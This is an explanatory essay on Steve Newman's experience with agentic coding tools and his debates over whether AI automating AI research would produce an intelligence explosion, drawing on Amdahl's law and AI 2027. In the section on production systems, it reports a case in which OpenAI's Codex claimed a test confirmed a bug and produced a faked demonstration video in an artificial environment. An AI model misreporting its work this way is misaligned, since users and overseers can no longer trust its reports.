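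Newman was most interested in the AI laboratories, where he thought an intelligence explosion might first appear in this form. In November 2025, he had only a few anecdotes about them, which suggested that their engineers were not working this way. ZenML's *Building Claude Code* describes a modest version of this practice on Anthropic's Claude Code team. The team keeps a shared file of instructions for the agent and adds to it several times a week. When a pull request contains a preventable mistake, a team member asks Claude to add a rule against it.

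In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person (quoted in Willison 2026). He listed Anthropic's safeguards, including extensive tests, automated code and security reviews, and programs that feed the software unusual inputs every day to make it fail. Without them, he said, a team can end up with a hard-to-maintain mess. Anthropic's engineers therefore worked hard on the system around the agent, as Newman's hyperproductive teams did.

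Cherny's advice on instruction files is also a reason to doubt that the gains compound indefinitely, since some of what a team accumulates only makes up for weaknesses that the next model will not have. According to ZenML, he tells users to delete a file that has grown too long and add rules back only when the model goes wrong, because each new model needs fewer rules.

### The factory analogy

Newman had predicted that if the new tools worked well only on small, new projects, people would build a great many of them. He developed this idea in *Discarding the Shaft-and-Belt Model of Software Development*, an essay he wrote for Second Thoughts after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

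A typical 19th-century factory could afford only one steam engine. Rotating shafts and hundreds of leather belts carried its power to the machines but could not carry it far, so owners stacked the machines on several floors. Electric motors were cheap enough for every machine to have its own, and wires could carry power a long way, so a factory could spread out over a single floor. The large gains came from this new layout, and an owner who replaced the steam engine with one big motor would have missed them.

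Newman thought the software industry was still organized around expensive code. When code is expensive, a company has to sell the same application to many people with different needs. Their requests make the application more complex, so the company needs a larger engineering team and more customers to pay for it. Newman, for example, had used the note-taking application Notion intensively for years but had touched only 3 of the 20 items in its main menu.

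Newman argued that agents could make small applications almost free, so each person or team could have software with only the features they needed. Users could ask an agent for a change and get it at once, without waiting for a product manager or a quarterly plan. Nobody would have to read the code, since the AI could explain it on request. If the code became messy after many changes, the AI could rewrite the application from scratch.

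Newman did not expect professional engineering to disappear. Small applications would still depend on browsers and cloud services built by large teams, just as electric factories depended on steam engines in power stations. Programs like Photoshop were also too complex for agents to handle alone. But he estimated that about half of all software engineers build internal applications for small organisations and departments, where the change could come quickly. This is a rough estimate, based on research by two AI models and consistent with his own impression of the industry.

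One reader pointed out that an online shop has a single website for all its customers, and asked what bespoke software would mean there. Another worried about bugs and forgotten use cases, and wondered whether AI would mostly combine existing open-source packages. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that most people's problems are "not software-shaped" and that people tend not to notice the ones that are. Jason Crawford, whose defence of small AI-made programs Newman cited, wrote on The Roots of Progress that by early 2026 he had built a to-do list, a website monitor and an iPad game without directing the coding in detail. But Crawford could already program, so his experience does not resolve Sun's objection.

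The suggestion to rewrite messy code from scratch is the hardest to apply to a production system. Old code is often the only record of why a system behaves as it does. A rewrite would preserve an oddity like the backwards-compatible line in METR's trial only if someone had specified it or written a test for it. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, agreed that code became disposable in 2025 but titled her article "AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less".

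### Fifteen projects with one user

Newman started using Claude Code in December 2025. By the time he appeared on the Cognitive Revolution in April 2026, he had built about 15 personal projects on evenings and weekends. He spent 15 to 20 hours a week on them at the peak, and later about half an hour a day. The projects are in TypeScript, a programming language he does not know, and he never reads the code. Three years earlier, GPT-4 could not write his short text-comparison program.

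The largest project is a message filter. Newman received a few hundred messages a day and was checking about five applications some 30 times a day in case a message was urgent. His software now collects messages from Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp, Signal and other services. For each message, it makes a single call to a language model, which uses a one-page rubric to judge whether the message is urgent. Newman wrote the rubric gradually, adding exceptions as they came up. Urgent messages appear on a second monitor beside the next three hours of his calendar.

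Newman was about three-quarters of the way through building the filter before he understood what he was making. The agent wrote the code, but he had to discover what he wanted by using each version and changing it. This was what he calls exploratory work, and it is hard to reconcile with his definition of hyperproductivity, under which deciding what the AI should do counts as a failure to delegate.

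His newsletter reader is simpler. He receives about 50 posts and newsletters a day, and a model writes two summaries of each, one short and one about a page long. He had planned to have the model compare each item with everything he had already read, but he found he could skim a summary in ten seconds and judge for himself.

Other tools did jobs that he would never have considered worth programming by hand. One clicks the five buttons he needs whenever he joins a video call. It took a couple of minutes to make and saves 15 seconds about three times a day. It made up the time spent on it within a few days, though it saves only about three hours over a working year.

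Connecting the message filter to other companies' services was by far the hardest part. WhatsApp offered no good connection, so a script on Newman's Mac reads the unencrypted database where WhatsApp's desktop app stores messages. For Twitter, he used an outside service he called "kind of shady", which checked about once an hour on the 80 or so people he follows. Setting up the servers and phone apps was easy for him because he already knew how such systems worked, but he could not say how a beginner would have managed.

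He also had to give up his habit of thinking a problem through before writing any code, which he had followed throughout his career because code was slow to write and test. He now thought it better to build something quickly, throw it away and try again.

Newman's main practical advice was to send the logs, which record what a program does, from every part of a system to one place. His servers, web pages and phone apps all write to a single database. When something breaks, he describes the problem in a sentence and starts a debugging procedure from Superpowers. Claude then looks for the cause in the logs instead of guessing. He said the logs almost always contained the information Claude needed.

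Newman was more cautious about what he let agents do. He ran Claude without permission prompts, but inside a container that isolated it from the rest of his computer. His messages stayed in Gmail, Slack and the other services, so if the filter failed, he would lose only a convenient way to view them. He had not let an agent answer his email or act on his messages. He considered such systems fundamentally insecure. Although he could not explain why so few people had reported disasters, he was content to let others try them first.

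For a time Newman tried to keep his agents busy all the time, as other users advised, but he found it stressful. Then he realised that "the agent's not important. I'm important." He now gives an agent its next task when it suits him, has between zero and five running at once, and believes that all his coding fits within a $200 subscription. He also worked intensively for a period on skills for Claude Code, but to his surprise this tailed off. Five months after defining hyperproductivity, he was using a toolkit that came out of it but was not practising it himself.

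### From one user to a production system

By April these projects had grown into a set of connected applications that ran on a laptop, a phone and cloud servers. Agents had repaired and extended them for several months, which is some evidence that agents can maintain code as well as write it. But Newman could skip code review largely because he was the only user. He knew what each tool should do, noticed when it didn't, and could put up with the fault. During the podcast, he discovered that his newsletter reader had produced no summaries for the past hour. He also released changes without first trying them in a separate test environment. He would not have done that at SentinelOne, where a failure in the data engine could have disrupted customers' security.

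He also took Claude's word that it had written many tests and was running them. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the software engineer Luu describes how this can go wrong. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one, reported that a test had confirmed it, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had made the video in an artificial environment designed to fake the failure. A person who uses his own tool will probably notice when a fix does not work, but in a production system customers may be the first to notice.

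Luu has seen a process with heavy testing and no code review produce better software than any process he knows that relies on review, and he is fairly comfortable releasing large amounts of code that way. At his own company, he built a system that turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes. People still review each fix and have so far found no false positives. Engineers may therefore be able to leave production code unread if they put the effort into tests and other checks, as Cherny described at Anthropic. Newman could skip most of that work because his mistakes did little harm.

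## What automated programming would do to the pace of AI progress

AI laboratories write a lot of software, so agents that automate programming also do part of the work of building better AI. If the better AI then does a larger part, each improvement could speed up the next. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement, and many predictions of superhuman AI within a few years depend on it. Newman has argued since 2023 that the loop could be much weaker than these forecasters expect.

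### When the loop speeds up

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), Newman argued that when AIs design their successors, each round of improvement might be smaller than the last. He was responding to the familiar argument that once an AI is slightly better than people at designing AI, it will design a better one, which will design a better one still, until capabilities explode. Suppose, for example, that a company spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the savings cannot fund an ever-larger research budget.

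Newman gave a cruder example in the comments. Ten million copies of GPT-8, with an IQ of 180, design a GPT-9 with an IQ of 190. Ten million copies of GPT-9 then design a GPT-10 with an IQ of only 195. If the gain keeps halving, the gains add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points, and no generation passes 200. Newman was objecting to people who treated an explosion as a mathematical certainty. He did not claim that gains would shrink this way, and he told one commenter that he was not calling an explosion impossible.

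Kokotajlo pointed him to a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could take off. As Newman quoted it in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the outcome depends on a number r. Each time the cumulative research input R doubles, the efficiency A of AI software (how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power) doubles r times:

A ∝ R^r

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of R takes twice as much research as the one before. If r is 1.5, the laboratory has 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as many researchers for twice the work, so it completes the next doubling of R in 71% of the time the last one took. If r is 0.5, it has only 1.4 times as many and takes 41% longer. Software progress therefore accelerates without added hardware only if r is greater than 1. Davidson thought this about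 65% likely. His best guess was that the acceleration would improve efficiency by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before returns fell too low to sustain it.

Newman called it a good model but expected a weaker effect. The last tasks left to people might be the hardest, so colleagues freed from routine work could not help with them. Senior researchers who gave up the routine work might also lose their feel for the field. And text written by people would become less useful for training as AI approached human ability. These points support a lower r but not the hard ceiling in his IQ example, because even with r below 1 software keeps improving, though more and more slowly.

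Later work has not settled the matter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson co-wrote, concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. It also concludes that laboratories could plausibly work around both the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about the most extreme outcome, in which growth heads towards infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that this can happen only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth that falls short of this can still be faster than exponential.

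In his 2023 post, Newman also estimated that if AI could do half the tasks in AI research, the effect would be roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and at 90% it would be like having ten times as many. He thought full automation might multiply the workforce by 100, but there would not be enough computing power to test all its ideas. At that stage, he could imagine either several years of doubled progress or AI merely keeping up the old pace as research became harder.

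### The bet against Amdahl's law

Newman's figures for half and 90% follow from Amdahl's law, which says how far speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A footnote to *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who can hand half his tasks to an AI. If the AI makes him ten times as productive at those tasks, his overall productivity rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If it makes him 1,000 times as productive at them, the factor is still just under 2.

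In April 2025 Newman applied Amdahl's law to AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. Its forecast estimates how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power, and then the multiplier by which AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* lists the median estimates. The shortened times in the table below assume that each multiplier stays constant until the next milestone, although in the forecast it rises. The last column shows the largest share of the work that could get no help from AI at each multiplier, according to Amdahl's law.

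| Milestone reached | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Time at that multiplier | Largest share without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 8 months | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 9 months | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 5 months | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | 0.05% |

Newman called multipliers of this size "pricing to perfection". Building a model involves many tasks, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some will be harder to automate than others.

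One commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI, which could excel at whatever slows people down most. Newman answered with a hypothetical example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 1/0.01 = 100 times faster.

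A limit of 100 rules out multipliers of 250 and 2,000 but not 25, and it hardly changes the forecast: the 95-year step takes 11 months instead of 5. The result depends on how much work the ten activities involve. If all 200 were the same size, the ten would make up 5% of the total and the limit would be 20. With a limit of 5, the three steps in the table would take more than 23 years. Newman knew of no public list of everything that goes into building a model, let alone a measurement of each part. Commenters suggested some parts that might be hard to automate, including the work of technicians who replace failed chips during a training run.

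Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the scenario's definitions rule out such gaps. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including anything that would otherwise hold it back, and works about 30 times faster. Even if it were no better than people at Newman's ten activities, it would finish them 30 times faster, raising the limit from 100 to 3,000. Any real limit would have to come from something like a shortage of computing power.

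Newman answered that speed and numbers cannot always replace quality. If AIs choose experiments badly, he wrote as snewman, "an army of very fast poor-experiment-choosers" might not be worth much. Greenblatt said that such AIs would not yet have reached the milestone. Newman had taken "AI researcher" to cover the work of people with that job title, but the scenario used it to cover nearly everything people do to improve models. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone.

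The concession moved Newman's objection to an earlier point in the forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher must be good at nearly everything, people have to build it without its help, and that could take longer than 3.4 years. Lifland inadvertently strengthened this point by arguing that a coding task lasting months offers few intermediate results that anyone can easily check, so AI might master such tasks only shortly before it masters less clear-cut work. Newman inferred that even a superhuman coder would have to be close to AGI.

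Amdahl's law also applies to the superhuman coder, which by definition covers only engineering. If researchers go on working as before, faster engineering alone can produce a fivefold speed-up only if engineering is at least 80% of the work. AI 2027 answered such calculations by arguing that AI can make the work better as well as faster. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did not speed it up, progress could more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman doubted that every bottleneck could be offset in this way. He also expected AI to learn to run experiments long before it learned to choose them well. Lifland disagreed, because he considered research taste a fairly general skill and saw early signs that AI could acquire it.

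Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, though he said this "could be a failure of my intuition". One commenter asked him to picture an AI company with only 300 researchers, mediocre and 100 times slower than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind OpenAI even with the same computing power, so having more, better and faster researchers should bring an enormous gain. Newman replied that improving models might involve activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

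The two sides moved closer together. Greenblatt also thought the multipliers were too high, but that some of the human-only times were too long as well. On balance, he expected somewhat slower progress than in the scenario, with a substantial chance of much slower progress. Newman found this view quite plausible.

### Ten times the research labour

Three months before the AI 2027 dispute, Newman and Greenblatt had argued about a smaller, nearer-term speed-up. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow and a fast path to AGI, which Newman defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, labs use AI wherever they can, but it only doubles the pace of the people looking for the next breakthrough, and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. Even on the fast path, he found it hard to imagine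 AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

Greenblatt considered an intermediate case, in which AI makes the researchers at a company like OpenAI as productive as if they worked ten times faster. He put the chance of this by January 2027 at about 20%, and thought that scaling up existing methods could well be enough.

Newman thought a tenfold speedup in AI progress would take something close to AGI. AI would have to do at least 90% of what researchers do, including many tasks that call for taste and unwritten knowledge. He suspected that a surprising amount of work was "AGI complete", meaning only an AI approaching general human ability could do it as well as a person. On this question he partly deferred to people who had worked on AI. If AI that was still far from AGI produced a tenfold speedup, he wrote, it would mean he was badly confused about the world, and he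 would probably expect AGI sooner.

Greenblatt replied that researchers could shift their effort to whatever AI did best. Suppose they divide their time equally between two lines of research that are equally useful and can replace each other, and AI speeds up one of them 30 times but not the other. If the researchers keep the same mix of work, Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9 times. If they all move to the first line, the speedup could exceed 10 times, even after allowing for diminishing returns. Newman accepted that this would have some impact. The size of the impact depends on how often one line of research can replace another, and a laboratory cannot make up for missing training data by doing more work on algorithms.

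Greenblatt also asked him to imagine junior staff who cost almost nothing, worked ten times faster than people and worked around the clock. Newman replied that someone has to set each task and check the result, and that managing a capable junior programmer had often taken him more effort than doing the job himself. He did not think he had ever been the sole technical lead of a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone, even when many of its members were senior. A researcher who delegated everything might also lose touch with the details that informed his judgment.

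Newman wondered whether AI research was different from work on production systems, since an experiment often only has to show whether an idea is promising. Greenblatt said that "junior" had been misleading, because he had in mind AIs about as good as a typical engineer at an AI company, which would need less supervision. He et al. later found queues for code review, which supports Newman's point about checking, but agents that test their own work have made checking less of a constraint than it was with junior programmers.

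Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought AI research was limited mainly by computing power and the taste of senior researchers. He argued that if the laboratories were short of competent engineers, they would already have hired more. He guessed that AI short of AGI would at most double the pace. Greenblatt replied that companies would be very glad to have fast engineers who worked for almost nothing. He added that he had been talking about labour, and that ten times the labour could produce much less than ten times the progress if computing power was scarce. Kokotajlo had allowed for the same effect in 2023, when he guessed that his OpenAI colleagues' research would go about ten times faster if they had AIs that were as good as they were but 100 times faster.

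### How to tell whether the loop is taking hold

When Newman described his two paths, he warned that people outside the laboratories might never see how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he has proposed several things to measure. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his first suggestion was to compare the pace of improvement with the growth in research spending. If progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, the feedback loop is weak, since spending has to level off eventually. Longer time horizons alone therefore don't show that AI is driving its own progress.

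Newman would also watch how much new models depend on training data produced by people, and whether AIs remain much cheaper than human researchers. He thought a takeoff would require AI to move beyond routine coding to contributions such as better training algorithms or new network designs, but that this alone would not be enough.

By 2025 he was more interested in how wide a range of tasks AI speeds up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* asks what share of the tasks in AI research AI makes 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times faster. Modest gains across a steadily wider range of tasks would count against his objections, while large gains on a fixed set of tasks would support them. Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI makes 30% of the work 100 times faster, the total gain is 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.4, and better AI for those same tasks adds almost nothing.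 Making all the work 1.5 times faster already gives a larger gain, which can keep growing as AI improves.

In ordinary software development, Demirer and colleagues measured far larger gains in writing code than in releasing software, which fits the narrower pattern. There is also a hint of this pattern in AI research. Designing evaluations, one of the activities Newman listed, is the task on which METR's researchers found none of the models' work useful in November 2026. By Greenblatt's reading, a model with such a gap is not yet a superhuman AI researcher. The result gives some support to Newman's doubts about how soon that milestone will come, but does not show how fast progress would be afterwards.

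It is harder to judge how much a shortage of computing power would matter. Greenblatt guessed that much better taste and flawless execution could make the same amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the best employee at an AI company probably uses computing power ten times as well as the median one, so an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would use it 10 × 10 = 100 times as well as that employee. This assumes that the gains from better taste continue far beyond the human range, which Greenblatt thought reasonable because he saw no slowdown within it. Newman wanted an indicator that would show whether this was happening, but could not suggest one.

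In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman also suggested that recent advances had revealed more of what separates AI from general human ability. The goal was therefore further away than people had thought, even though AI was approaching it faster. He admitted that this was an intuition he had no real evidence for.

One of the scenario's authors drew the opposite lesson from the same years. His median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, partly because he had underestimated both benchmark scores and AI's practical effects. Newman accepted that a record like this was a reason to rely less on Hofstadter's law, but he still gave weight to the gap between models' benchmark scores and what they could do in practice.
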